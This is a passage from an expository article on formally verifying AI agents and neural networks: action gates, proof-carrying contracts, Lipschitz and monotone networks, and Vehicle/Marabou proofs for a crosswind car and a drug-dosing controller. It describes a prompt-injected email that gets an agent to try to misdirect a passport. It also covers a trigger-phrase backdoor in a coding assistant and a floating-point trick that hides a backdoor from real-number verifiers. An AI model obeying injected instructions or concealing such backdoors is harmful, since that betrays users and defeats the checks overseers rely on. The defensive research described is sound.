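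Koomullil tested the gate in a closed-off file system, with GPT-5 as the agent. GPT-5 refused more than 95% of injected instructions, which would have left few unsafe actions to test the gate on, so Koomullil inserted 18 directly into the runs. The gate blocked 12 of them, and a simpler filter that looked for forbidden text patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six legitimate but destructive actions, such as permitted deletions.

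Koomullil had set a target of 95% for the gate and reports the result as a failure. Five of the six actions that got through were deletions within the rules' limit of five. The sixth moved a recently modified file, and the rules for moving files had no condition on a file's age. The six actions don't contradict the theorem, because they all satisfied the conditions Koomullil had written.

A gate of this kind needs a test that it can run on every proposal. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, removes that requirement by making the agent submit a proof with every tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is valid. The Airlock also works out what the agent must prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier statement. The proof must show that the call respects the agreed constraints in every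 outcome that the model of the tool allows, from every state that the agent cannot rule out. If a payment might carry a fee of up to 5, the agent has to prove that the budget can also cover the fee.

Finding a proof takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock keeps running its own fallback control step, in which it waits, repairs the state or ends the contract. A proof must remain valid for a stated number of control steps after the observation it is based on.

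In the worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent and sets a budget of 2,000 euros. The agent may send the family's passport only to the consulate. When an email tells it to send the passport to another address, the agent tries to do so. The statement it would have to prove is false, so the Airlock rejects the call without having to detect that the email is an attack.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi prove that the constraints hold at every instant, for any agent and any sequence of requests. Their induction has the same form as the one for the simple gate, and they have formalised the theory in Lean. They assume that the proof checker is sound, that the models of the tools cover everything that can happen, that the control step preserves the constraints, and that the Airlock runs as described. The travel example is an illustration. They leave practical evaluation to future work, so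 they give no figures on how often an agent would find its proofs in time.

### States with no way out

The invariant theorem assumes that every acceptable state has a safe action. The spending agent met this condition because it could always pay nothing.

Suppose now that a subscription takes 15 from the account after every turn. A balance of 30 is above the floor of 20, but the charge reduces it to 15 even if the agent pays nothing. A gate that had to prove that the floor would still hold after the charge would no longer compile, because paying 0 no longer guarantees this.

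If the subscription has k turns left, a stronger invariant solves the problem:

```
balance ≥ 20 + 15k
```

Paying 0 now leaves at least 20 + 15(k − 1), which is what the invariant requires for the next turn. Under this invariant, the agent can spend less. With three turns left and a balance of 100, it can pay at most 35, so the gate rejects the opening request for 50. If the subscription never ends and no money comes in, no invariant works, because every balance eventually falls below the floor.

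Physical systems have many states in which no safe action is left. A car can be so close to an obstacle that even full braking would end in a crash, and Fulton and Platzer excluded such starting positions. Uncertainty about the environment makes the problem worse. A later paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), describes an agent that starts with several possible models of its environment, takes only actions that all of them permit, and discards a model when observations contradict it. The method explicitly requires that some action always be acceptable under every remaining model, which becomes harder to satisfy when a cautious designer adds more models.

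Stopping is often a poor fallback for software agents too. An agent that has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another should not stop there. The designer could make the transfer a single action, or prove that the agent can always reverse the withdrawal.

### Conditions a program cannot test

Lean can compile `if Allowed s a` into an executable program only if it has an algorithm for deciding whether `Allowed s a` holds. A program can compare a balance with a floor, look up a file's owner or count deletions. It cannot decide in this way whether a message misleads its reader, because that depends on what is true and what the reader will come to believe, and the program's data contains neither. The programmer could ban certain phrases, but a message can mislead without using any of them.

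If the agent supplies a proof, no algorithm is needed, but the proof still requires a definition of "misleading" and facts to start from. For judgements that no formula captures, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* lets the parties appoint an "expert", for example a particular language model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. In the travel example, such an expert rates hotels, and the agent may book only those with a recorded rating of at least 7. The theorem guarantees that the hotel has this rating, but not that the family will like it, and Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi point out that someone could write a hotel's description to win a favourable verdict. The contract prevents the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a better answer, but the outcome then depends on a single answer from a model.

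Checking even a simple condition is reliable only if the observation it uses is still accurate when the action takes place. Suppose two agents share an account containing 50, and each has its own gate. Both ask to pay 30 at the same moment. Both gates read a balance of 50, find that 30 + 20 ≤ 50, and release the payment, which leaves the account at −10. Both proofs were valid for a balance of 50. A single gate that handles one request at a time prevents this, provided that no other program can take money from the account.

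The state may also need to include much more than a balance. According to *LEANGUARD*, whether an agent may issue a refund or change an account can depend on its earlier actions, what the user has seen and authorised, and whether somebody has already attempted the operation. The gate therefore establishes these facts from trusted evidence before applying its rules.

### Harm from permitted steps

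An invariant limits accumulated harm only if the state records the quantity that accumulates. A rule that no single payment may exceed 50 permits a thousand payments of 50. The balance floor of 20 gives better protection because the balance reflects every earlier payment. If the balance starts at 100 and there is no income, total payments can never exceed 80.

Rate limits need the same care, because a limit of five deletions a day permits 1,825 in a year.

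To protect private information, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests recording which documents go to which recipients and requiring every such pair to be on an approved list. This invariant is easy to check, but it treats each document separately. Ten approved documents may together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. To rule this out, the invariant would have to describe what a recipient could infer by combining all the documents with what they already knew.

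Tracking more of the state also makes a shield harder to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm must solve a game over every combination of the quantities it tracks, and even their example with one tank and one valve produced a game with 602 states.

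## Networks that satisfy a property whatever their weights

A gate checks a model's actions one at a time. A designer can also build the model so that certain outputs are impossible from the start. The proof then depends only on the network's form, meaning its layers and how they connect, and it holds for every setting of the weights:

```lean
theorem built_in : ∀ w : Weights, P (net w)
```

Training changes only `w`, so a retrained network needs no new proof.

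The weakest guarantee of this kind concerns the sizes of arrays. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights, adds some further numbers, and applies a simple function called the activation to each result. The multiplication makes sense only if the sizes match. As *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) explains, the dependently typed language Idris can state this in the type of matrix multiplication:

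```
Mat p q → Mat q r → Mat p r
```

A network that passes the compiler's check returns the right number of outputs, but their values can be anything.

### Outputs that can only rise

A lender may require that a higher income never lower an applicant's credit score. Such a score is monotone in income. Developers often train for monotonicity by penalising violations on the training examples, but this doesn't guarantee it for other applicants. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, build monotonicity into the network instead.

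If all the weights in a layer are zero or positive, raising an input cannot lower any of the layer's sums. Applying an activation function that never decreases as its input rises preserves this, and so does stacking layers, so the network's output cannot fall either. To keep the weights non-negative without interfering with training, the network uses |W|, the absolute values of a matrix W that training adjusts freely. Only some inputs need this treatment. In one test dataset, on loan defaults, 5 of the 28 inputs are monotone.

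Requiring non-negative weights can prevent a network from learning some monotone functions. The activation ReLU returns max(0, x), whose graph bends upward, and a stack of non-negative layers with ReLU can represent only functions that bend upward. Such a network could not learn a score that rises steeply at low incomes and then levels off. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers can approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, min(0, x). Their final design uses the sign of each weight to choose between the two. It matched or beat other monotone methods on five datasets, with 94% accuracy on heart disease against 90% for the runner-up. They did not compare it with an unconstrained network, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, is lost by requiring monotonicity.

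Monotonicity also reduces the computation needed for later checks. If every input lies between a lower and an upper limit, the output lies between the outputs at those limits, so two runs of the network bound its output over the whole range. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a monotone architecture for safety certification and proves that it can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes.

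### Outputs that cannot change fast

Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody sees the difference, and many networks will then classify it differently. A bound on the network's rate of change limits this. A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and x′,

```
‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖
```

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input moves its output at most L times as far. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how to guarantee such a bound. Each matrix can stretch a vector by at most a fixed factor, and these factors multiply across layers, so a network in which no layer stretches anything satisfies the bound with L = 1. One way to achieve this is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ) in the network, which is a rotation for every θ and so preserves the length of every vector.

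A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the winning score leads by m, no change to the input smaller than m/√2 can alter the answer. A lead of 1.4 therefore protects against every change up to about 0.99, and calculating this requires only one run of the network. Brau and colleagues point out that a stable answer may still be wrong. The calculation also needs a true upper bound on L. A common method for estimating how far a matrix stretches vectors approaches the true value from below, so stopping early overstates the protected range.

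The bound reduces accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained rate-bounded networks with up to two billion weights on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The largest classified 57.0% of test images correctly. It was both correct and provably stable on 41.2% against changes of size 36/255, equivalent to shifting one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps out of 255. A network of the same size trained for changes of size 1 was correct on only 41.0%, and both correct and provably stable on 22.4%.

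Rate bounds are harder to guarantee for language models. These models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to move information between positions in a text. The input to attention determines both the values it mixes and their proportions, so the output can change ever faster as the inputs grow. According to *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), ordinary attention has no overall rate bound when inputs can be arbitrarily large.

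Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified attention to give it a Lipschitz bound. Their transformer with 145 million weights and a bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary one, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264, which is useless as a guarantee. Yet on a batch of 393,000 pieces of text, the largest activation inside the network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The bound is far larger than the network's actual behavior suggests because it is calculated by assuming the worst case in every layer at once.

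### Outputs moved into a permitted set

A designer who knows which outputs are acceptable can add a last layer that moves every other output to the nearest acceptable one. This is called projection. For a single limit of the form a·y ≤ b, the layer computes

```
P(y) = y − max(0, a·y − b) · a / ‖a‖²
```

Suppose a network divides a budget of 10 between two projects, so that a = (1, 1) and b = 10, and its earlier layers output y = (8, 6). Then a·y = 14, which is 4 over budget, and ‖a‖² = 2. The layer subtracts 4 · (1, 1)/2 = (2, 2) and returns (6, 4), which adds up to 10. It would return y = (3, 4) unchanged. In general, a·P(y) equals a·y if y is within the limit and b otherwise, so the limit holds whatever the weights.

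The layer corrects outputs much as a run-time shield does, but it is part of the network during training, so the earlier layers learn with the correction in place. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) extends the formula to several limits at once. These limits may depend on the input, but they must be compatible and not too numerous. The paper also proves that the resulting networks can approximate any continuous function that obeys the limits. With a single limit, this is because projecting a point never moves it further from any point in the permitted set, so the projection cannot worsen an approximation to a permitted function.

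Projection can reduce performance much less than a rate bound does, because if the right answer always obeys the limit, the limit excludes only wrong answers. *HardNet++* (2026) reports no loss of optimality on a control problem with nonlinear limits, which its method enforces to any chosen tolerance under certain regularity conditions. Projection can still impair training. According to *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), researchers understand less well how close such networks come to the best solution, particularly when the last layer changes the outputs a lot.

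*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses a layer that projects onto any convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The layer approaches the projection over a fixed number of steps, so some limits hold only approximately. Grontas and colleagues used it to plan routes for fleets of vehicles, with limits on position, speed and acceleration. The positions that avoid an obstacle do not form a convex set, because the straight line between two of them may run through the obstacle. Grontas and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work.

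### An architecture compiled from a type

*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (Sargsyan, 2026) derives a network's form from a type. The aim is for a network that has learned the parts of a task to handle new combinations of them. In the experiments, the network receives a word such as `abba` and must draw a curve on a surface. Each letter stands for a loop that starts and ends at a fixed base point. On a torus, the surface of a doughnut, `a` goes around one way and `b` the other.

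An ordinary inductive type lists ways to construct values. A higher inductive type can also list paths between values, and paths between those paths. The torus is specified like this:

```
base   : T²
loop_a : base = base
loop_b : base = base
surf   : loop_a · loop_b = loop_b · loop_a
```

The last line means that sliding the curve across the surface can deform "a, then b" into "b, then a". Sargsyan turns each loop into a small network that draws a closed curve from the base point, the dot into joining curves end to end, and each equation into a network that learns the deformation. Whatever the weights, the whole network's output for two words joined together is the two outputs joined together, and words that the equations make equal give curves that can be deformed into each other.

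The first condition is easy to prove in Lean if a curve is a list of points:

```lean
def decode (g : Gen → List Point) : List Gen → List Point
  | []     => []
  | a :: w => g a ++ decode g w

theorem joins (g : Gen → List Point) (u v : List Gen) :
    decode g (u ++ v) = decode g u ++ decode g v := by
  induction u with
  | nil => simp [decode]
  | cons a u ih => simp [decode, ih]
```

Here `g` stands for the networks that draw the loops, and the theorem holds for every `g`, including one that draws nonsense.

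Sargsyan also proves that attention with softmax, the usual function for choosing the mixing proportions, cannot meet both conditions. Softmax never makes a proportion exactly zero, so every position influences every other. If `ab` and `ba` count as equal, the network must draw the same curve for both, and therefore also the same curve for `uab` and `uba`, where `u` is any word. But with softmax, the letters after `u` influence the part of the curve drawn for `u`, so their different order changes the result.

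The theorem is stated too strongly. It requires attention to produce identical curves for equal words, whereas the compiled network needs only curves that can be deformed into each other. "a, then b" and "b, then a" usually give different curves, so the compiled network would usually fail the stricter requirement too. Sargsyan's torus program produces identical curves for them, but only because it counts the letters and ignores their order, which breaks the exact joining. The theorem is also supposed to cover every setting of the weights, yet a transformer that stays at the base point whatever its input meets both conditions trivially. A more general theorem in the appendix covers only "generic" weights, which leaves room for such exceptions.

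The networks trained on words of one or two letters. At ten letters, their errors per letter (average squared distances between the drawn and the correct points) were as follows:

| Surface | Best compiled network | Best other network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2.0 |
| Two circles joined at a point | 0.054 | 0.297 | 5.5 |
| Klein bottle | 0.82 | 1.76 | 2.1 |

On the two circles, a transformer's error was 0.537, ten times that of the compiled network. The Klein bottle is a closed surface on which going around loop b reverses the direction of loop a. For words in which this reversal plays a part, the learned deformation cut the error from 1.52 to 0.82.

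The advantage is large, but the tasks are small and suit the method. On the two circles, the compiled network's error per letter grew from 0.002 for two-letter words to 0.054 for ten-letter words, although in theory it should be constant. This may be partly because every network had to output 64 points whatever the length of the word.

Sargsyan formalised part of the theory in Cubical Agda, a proof assistant that supports higher inductive types. The formalised part includes the torus, the fact that `ab` and `ba` differ on the two circles, the theorem about joining, and an abstract theorem that exact joining is incompatible with every part influencing every other. Sargsyan did not formalise the claim that softmax attention makes every part influence every other, which is the step that fails for the transformer that ignores its input. The Klein bottle's equation and its learned deformation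 are also unformalised. An automatic compiler from Agda types to training code is planned but not yet built.

### What an untrained network already satisfies

Before any training, Sargsyan's network already joins its curves perfectly, although the curves have the wrong shapes. Every guarantee for all weights has this feature, because the random weights `w₀` at the start of training are one of the settings it covers:

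```lean
example (h : ∀ w, P (net w)) : P (net w₀) := h w₀
```

If a property P holds whatever the weights, it also holds for a random network, so P cannot describe anything that training added. A random network cannot translate French and has learned no goals, so no theorem of this form can prove that a network translates French well or has learned to pursue its user's goals.

A property that even an untrained network has can still matter for safety, because safety is often the absence of some behavior. A random network with the projection layer never exceeds the budget of 10. This is still worth knowing about the trained network, because without the layer, training could have produced one that overspends. The same reasoning applies beyond spending limits. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) uses projection when a network learns the equations of motion of an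 unknown system. The learned equations are guaranteed to be stable if another learned function meets a certain condition. But an engineer can apply this guarantee to the real system only if the learned equations are close to the true ones, and only training can make them close.

Excluding dangerous functions also requires a constraint that separates them from useful ones. Min and Azizan's approximation theorem shows that their limits do little harm to performance. It also means that the budget network can approximate every continuous rule for dividing up to 10 between the two projects, including a rule that gives everything to a fraudulent project.

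Suppose two coding assistants have the same architecture and write the same good programs, except that one adds a back door when the request contains a certain phrase. A rate bound could forbid this sudden switch between similar requests, but a useful assistant needs sudden switches too, since adding the word "not" to a request can reverse what the user wants. To exclude only the back door, the designer would need a formal rule for which programs are acceptable answers to which requests. Because the two assistants differ only in their weights, a proof that one of them has no back door has to use its particular weights.

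## Joining a proof about one trained network to a proof about the whole system

A proof that uses one network's weights covers only that network. Whether a car stays on the road also depends on the wind, the sensors and the code that turns the network's output into steering. Proof assistants work well for reasoning about wind and steering, but are hard to use with thousands of weights that have no individual meaning. Neural network verifiers are specialised solvers that can handle those weights. They prove or refute a stated bound on one network's outputs over a range of inputs, but they don't model the wind or the steering.

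Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the work between the two kinds of tool. They write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the trained network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. The goal is to prove a safety property Φ of the whole system. To get there, they choose a condition ψ on the network alone and prove two statements:

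```
ψ(N)
∀ f, ψ(f) → Φ(W(S(f)))
```

A solver proves that the trained network N satisfies ψ. A person then uses a proof assistant to prove that any function f satisfying ψ makes the whole system safe, which requires no knowledge of the weights. Since a proof of an implication is a function, combining the two takes one line:

```lean
theorem combine (all : ∀ f, ψ f → Φ (W (S f))) (one : ψ N) :
    Φ (W (S N)) := all N one
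```

If engineers retrain the network, they have to run the solver again, but the proof about the world remains valid. Finding ψ is the hard part, because it has to be strong enough to make the system safe but weak enough for a trained network to satisfy.

### A car in a crosswind

The main example comes from Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore, who published it in 1990 with a hand-written controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures how far the car is from the middle of the road, with an error of at most 0.25. The controller receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The car must never be more than 3 units from the middle. The documentation of Imandra, a proof assistant used in industry, contains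 a proof of this for the original controller. Daggitt and colleagues replace that controller with a small neural network.

Each step updates the wind w, the position p, the sensor reading x and the sideways velocity v:

```
w′ = w + d                      |d| ≤ 1
p′ = p + v + w′
x′ = p′ + e′                    |e′| ≤ 0.25
v′ = v + controller(x′, x)
```

The condition ψ is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

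```
|controller(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25
```

The network's output has to stay within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀. Let δ be the difference, so that the network returns x₁ − 2x₀ + δ.

To see why this keeps the car on the road, consider three positions in a row: p_old, p_now and p_next. In the latest step the car moved by p_now − p_old, which is its sideways velocity plus the wind. In the next step it moves by the same amount, except that the wind shifts by d and the controller changes the velocity:

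```
p_next = p_now + (p_now − p_old) + d + controller(x₀, x₁)
       = 2·p_now − p_old + d + x₁ − 2x₀ + δ
```

The current reading x₀ is p_now + e_now, and the previous reading x₁ is p_old + e_old. Substituting these makes both positions cancel:

```
p_next = d − 2·e_now + e_old + δ
```

The next position therefore depends only on the wind shift, the two sensor errors and the network's deviation from the formula. Its distance from the middle is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3.

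Suppose the car has just drifted from 1 to 2, and the sensor read 1.2 and then 1.8. The formula gives 1.2 − 3.6 = −2.4. If the network returns −2.1 instead, then δ = 0.3. If the wind now shifts by 0.5, the car moves to 2 + 1 + 0.5 − 2.1 = 1.4. Adding the errors gives the same result, 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4.

The argument works only if both readings are within 3.25, because ψ covers only that range. If the last two positions were within 3, both readings are within 3.25, so the next position is also within 3. A car that starts in the middle with no wind and no sideways velocity is at most 1 unit from the middle after the first step. By induction, it never leaves the road as long as the wind and the sensor error stay within their limits.

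Most automated tools instead compute which states the network, software and world together could reach after n steps. According to Daggitt and colleagues, these tools slow down as n grows and rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. The induction has no such limit because it uses a fact about the network that holds at every step.

Daggitt and colleagues chose a small example so that it would fit in a paper. It is easier than most control problems because x₁ − 2x₀ is already a good controller, and the network only has to imitate it roughly. A designer could even guarantee ψ for every setting of the weights without a solver, by adding a gate that moves any output more than 1.2 from the formula back to 1.2 from it. A solver is more useful for conditions that such a gate cannot enforce, such as monotonicity, which concerns the outputs for two different inputs, while a gate handles only one input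 at a time. A solver can also reveal that the network is wrong before the car is built, whereas a gate would correct the network's output on the road without reporting the error.

### From metres to network inputs

The network does not receive readings in metres. Networks train best on inputs of similar size, so a line of code first converts each reading x, between −4 and 4, into a number z between 0 and 1:

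```
z = (x + 4) / 8
```

The safety proof needs ψ in metres, but the solver is given only the network, so it works with z. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two. Proof assistants could in principle handle the conversion, but a person would have to write and reason about conditions on numbers that aren't meaningful to people. Solvers can't handle arbitrary conversion code.

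For the car, the conversion is simple enough to do by hand. Since x = 8z − 4, the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. If y is the network's output, then

```
y + 2x₀ − x₁ = y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ − 4
```

The solver looks for inputs that break ψ, and there are two ways to break it:

```
16z₀ − 8z₁ + y ≤ 2.75       output too low
16z₀ − 8z₁ + y ≥ 5.25       output too high
```

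If no z₀ and z₁ in the permitted range satisfy either inequality, ψ holds.

Doing this by hand for a network that reads images would mean rewriting conditions on tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues built a language and compiler, also named Vehicle, that does it automatically. The user describes the network and the property in metres:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

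@property
safe = forall x . inRange x => nearFormula x
```

The user defines `inRange`, `nearFormula` and the conversion to z as ordinary functions in the same file. Vehicle is dependently typed. The type `Tensor Real [2]` includes the number of readings, so a specification that uses a third reading does not compile. If the solver finds inputs that break the property, Vehicle converts them back into metres so an engineer can see which readings cause the failure.

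The same file also helps train the network. Vehicle turns the property into a number that measures how badly the network violates it, and training reduces that number. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) describes one scheme in which true becomes 0 and false becomes 1. If a and b are the values of A and B, "A or B" becomes a·b, and "A and B" becomes a + b − a·b. For "every x", the program samples some values of x. A network that scores well on the samples may still violate the property elsewhere, so the solver has to check it after training.

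Vehicle's solver, Marabou, accepts only linear conditions. It can compare sums of inputs and outputs, as in the car example, but not products of them. It also cannot handle a property such as "for every x there is a y". Vehicle rejects these specifications with an explanation. The limit to linear conditions is a serious restriction for physical systems, since many laws of motion are not linear. Solvers for nonlinear conditions exist, but Daggitt and colleagues have not connected them to Vehicle.

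### What the kernel checks

After Marabou has verified the network, Vehicle can export the specification to the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved in each that the car never leaves the road.

The exported files give the proof assistant a name for an unknown function and the assertion that this function satisfies ψ, but they don't contain the network itself. Daggitt warns that just writing a network down can crash a proof assistant. According to the 2024 paper by Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while solvers had handled networks with millions.

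The form of the assertion differs between the systems. According to Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, Rocq by default receives an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. The user can also supply a record of Marabou's result that includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the network file. Rocq then accepts ψ as long as the file's hash is unchanged. Agda also checks the hash, but only when it first processes the exported file or when that exported file changes. An engineer who retrains the network during an Agda session therefore gets no warning that the proof is out of date.

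In Isabelle, ψ is an assumption of the theorem instead of an axiom. The kernel has fully checked that any controller satisfying ψ keeps the car on the road. Having ψ in the theorem statement makes it easier to see that someone still has to establish it for the actual network.

The complete argument about the car relies on several tools:

| Step | Basis for believing it |
|---|---|
| Any f that satisfies ψ keeps the car on the road | The proof assistant's kernel checks it |
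| The solver's queries have the same meaning as ψ | An Agda proof covers the translation method, and a Haskell program carries it out |
| No permitted input violates ψ | Marabou's answer |
| The network file has not changed since | A hash, in Agda and Rocq only |
| The exported ψ has the same meaning as the original | A proof on paper covers part of the translation |

Samuel Teuber and colleagues combined a solver with KeYmaera X in a similar way, but they joined the two results by hand. Vehicle automates this step, which requires users to trust its compiler. Daggitt and colleagues consider this risk low because the language is small.

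The paper's appendix, which prints the files Vehicle generated for the car, shows how a mistake could go undetected. The Agda, Isabelle and Imandra files scale a reading as (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file, as printed, computes x + 4/8. This may be only a printing error. But if a working file contained it, its axiom would describe the network's output at x + 0.5, which Marabou never examined, and Rocq's kernel would still accept the axiom.

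### A controller for drug doses

The second case study by Daggitt and colleagues is a simulated device that gives the antibiotic vancomycin. It is more complex than the car example because the drug's concentration in the patient changes continuously, while the car moves in separate steps. A network chooses each dose from the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight and current drug concentration. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, at any moment and after any number of doses.

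The model treats the body as a single pool of blood with volume V. The blood absorbs the drug at a rate kₐ and eliminates it at a rate kₑ. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes

```
C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (exp(−kₑ·t) − exp(−kₐ·t))
```

The concentration from a single dose peaks at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. Daggitt and colleagues require the time between doses to be at least this long, so the concentration from earlier doses is already falling when the next dose arrives. Their condition ψ is that the current concentration plus the peak concentration from the new dose is at most the limit.

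The proof is by induction on the number of doses. After a new dose, the earlier doses never contribute more than they did at the moment of dosing, and the new dose never contributes more than its peak. By ψ, the sum of these two amounts stays within the limit. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines because it has to establish facts about derivatives, maxima and exponentials. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a neural controller keeps a continuous system safe for all time.

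The generated Rocq file uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30. With these values the peak comes after about 0.25 time units, and each unit of the drug raises the concentration by at most 0.0415. If the patient's concentration is 10, the network can therefore give a dose of up to about 480.

The induction covers any positive rates as long as kₐ and kₑ differ, but Marabou checks the network for one choice of rates at a time, so a patient with different rates needs another run. The check also covers only temperatures between 36.5 and 40 degrees and weights between 50 and 100 kilograms, which excludes a patient with a fever of 41 degrees. The theorem rules out an overdose, but not a dose too small to cure the infection. Daggitt and colleagues trained this network from the specification to show that some network can satisfy it, not that this one treats infections well.

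They also had to adapt ψ, because Marabou handles strict inequalities poorly. When the concentration is at or below 99% of the limit, the adapted version requires the dose to keep it below the limit. In the last 1%, it only requires the dose to be less than 0.001. As printed in the appendix, this allows a tiny dose for a patient exactly at the limit, which could push the concentration over the limit by about 0.00004. That is too little for a patient to notice, but it makes the condition Marabou checked slightly weaker than the one the induction assumes.

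### Certificates for a solver's answer

In all of these proofs, the kernel accepts Marabou's result that the network satisfies ψ without checking it. Marabou is a large program and may have bugs. A solver can remove the need for this trust by producing a certificate that a simpler program can use to check the result.

For networks that use the activation ReLU, max(0, x), certificates rest on simple arithmetic. ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so the solver can split its search into cases in which every condition is linear. If a case contains no violation, there are numbers by which one can multiply its inequalities so that they add up to a contradiction. (This is a form of Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities.)

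Suppose a network computes y = 3·max(0, x) for inputs x ≤ 1, and the claim is that y is always below 4. An input x ≤ 1 that gives y ≥ 4 would violate the claim.

- If x ≥ 0, then y = 3x. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 3 gives y ≤ 3, which contradicts y ≥ 4.
- If x < 0, then y = 0, which also contradicts y ≥ 4.

The certificate lists the two cases and the multiplier 3. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and then does the arithmetic. As with a kernel, it doesn't matter how the solver found the multiplier.

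In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for making a neural network verifier produce proofs. In 2025, Remi Desmartin and colleagues published a checker for such proofs and used Imandra to verify the checker itself. Daggitt and colleagues report that the checker can import proofs from Marabou, and they expect to connect proof certificates to Vehicle. A user could then, for example, replace the unknown controller in Isabelle with the actual network and use the certificate to prove the assumption ψ. But this requires writing out the network in Isabelle, so its size would again be a problem.

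### A shared language for solvers

A certificate proves the answer to a particular query, so the solver and the checker have to agree on what the query means. Many solvers read queries in a format called VNN-LIB. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain that the first version had no formal grammar and that solvers had adopted incompatible variants. The first version also did not define what a query meant, which made it impossible to prove that a solver had answered one correctly.

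Version 2.0 supplies a grammar, a type system and a precise meaning. A query is satisfiable if some input makes all of its assertions true. After a line with the version number, the search for outputs that are too low in the car example could look like this:

```
(declare-network car
  (declare-input Z real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= Z[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= Z[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= Z[1] 0.09375))
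(assert (<= Z[1] 0.90625))
(assert (<= (+ (* 16.0 Z[0]) (* -8.0 Z[1]) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" has found that the output is never too low.

A query can now also refer to the same network twice. To test whether a credit score is monotone in income, a user can declare two copies of the network, assert that the second applicant earns more, and ask for a case in which the second score is lower. The first version allowed only one network with one input and one output. Users had to merge the copies into a new file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

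The network is stored in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics either. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", which lists what any file format must supply, including its number types and the mathematical function each file represents. Somebody still has to write the network theory for ONNX. An industry working group has been preparing a semantics for part of the format since 2024, but it has no release date.

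Roy and colleagues formalised the whole standard in Agda, which rules out inconsistencies in it but does not show that any solver follows the standard. Several solver teams have promised support, and Roy and colleagues planned to use version 2.0 in the 2026 VNN-COMP, the annual solver competition. A common certificate format is only a proposal so far.

The type `real` in the query above explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers. No computer runs the network that way, and Roy and colleagues warn that the solver's answer may be wrong for the network as deployed. They allow such queries because many existing solvers work only with real numbers and would otherwise fall outside the standard.

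### When rounding breaks a proof

Networks usually run on floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds the result of every operation to fit. The order of operations therefore matters:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

In the upper line, adding 1 has no effect because the nearest 32-bit number to 100,000,001 is 100,000,000.

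Someone could hide a back door in this difference. Let

```
b = 1 − ((100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000)
```

The value of b is 0 over the real numbers but 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. If a network adds a large multiple of b to one of its outputs, a solver that reasons about real numbers will correctly prove that the addition changes nothing, but the output will jump when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

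Researchers have known about this weakness for years. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) recount in *TorchLean* that Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 how to exploit numerical error to refute robustness guarantees, which state that small changes to an input cannot alter the network's answer. In 2025, Szász and colleagues argued more generally that a verifier can be sound for the real-number model of a network without being sound for the deployed network.

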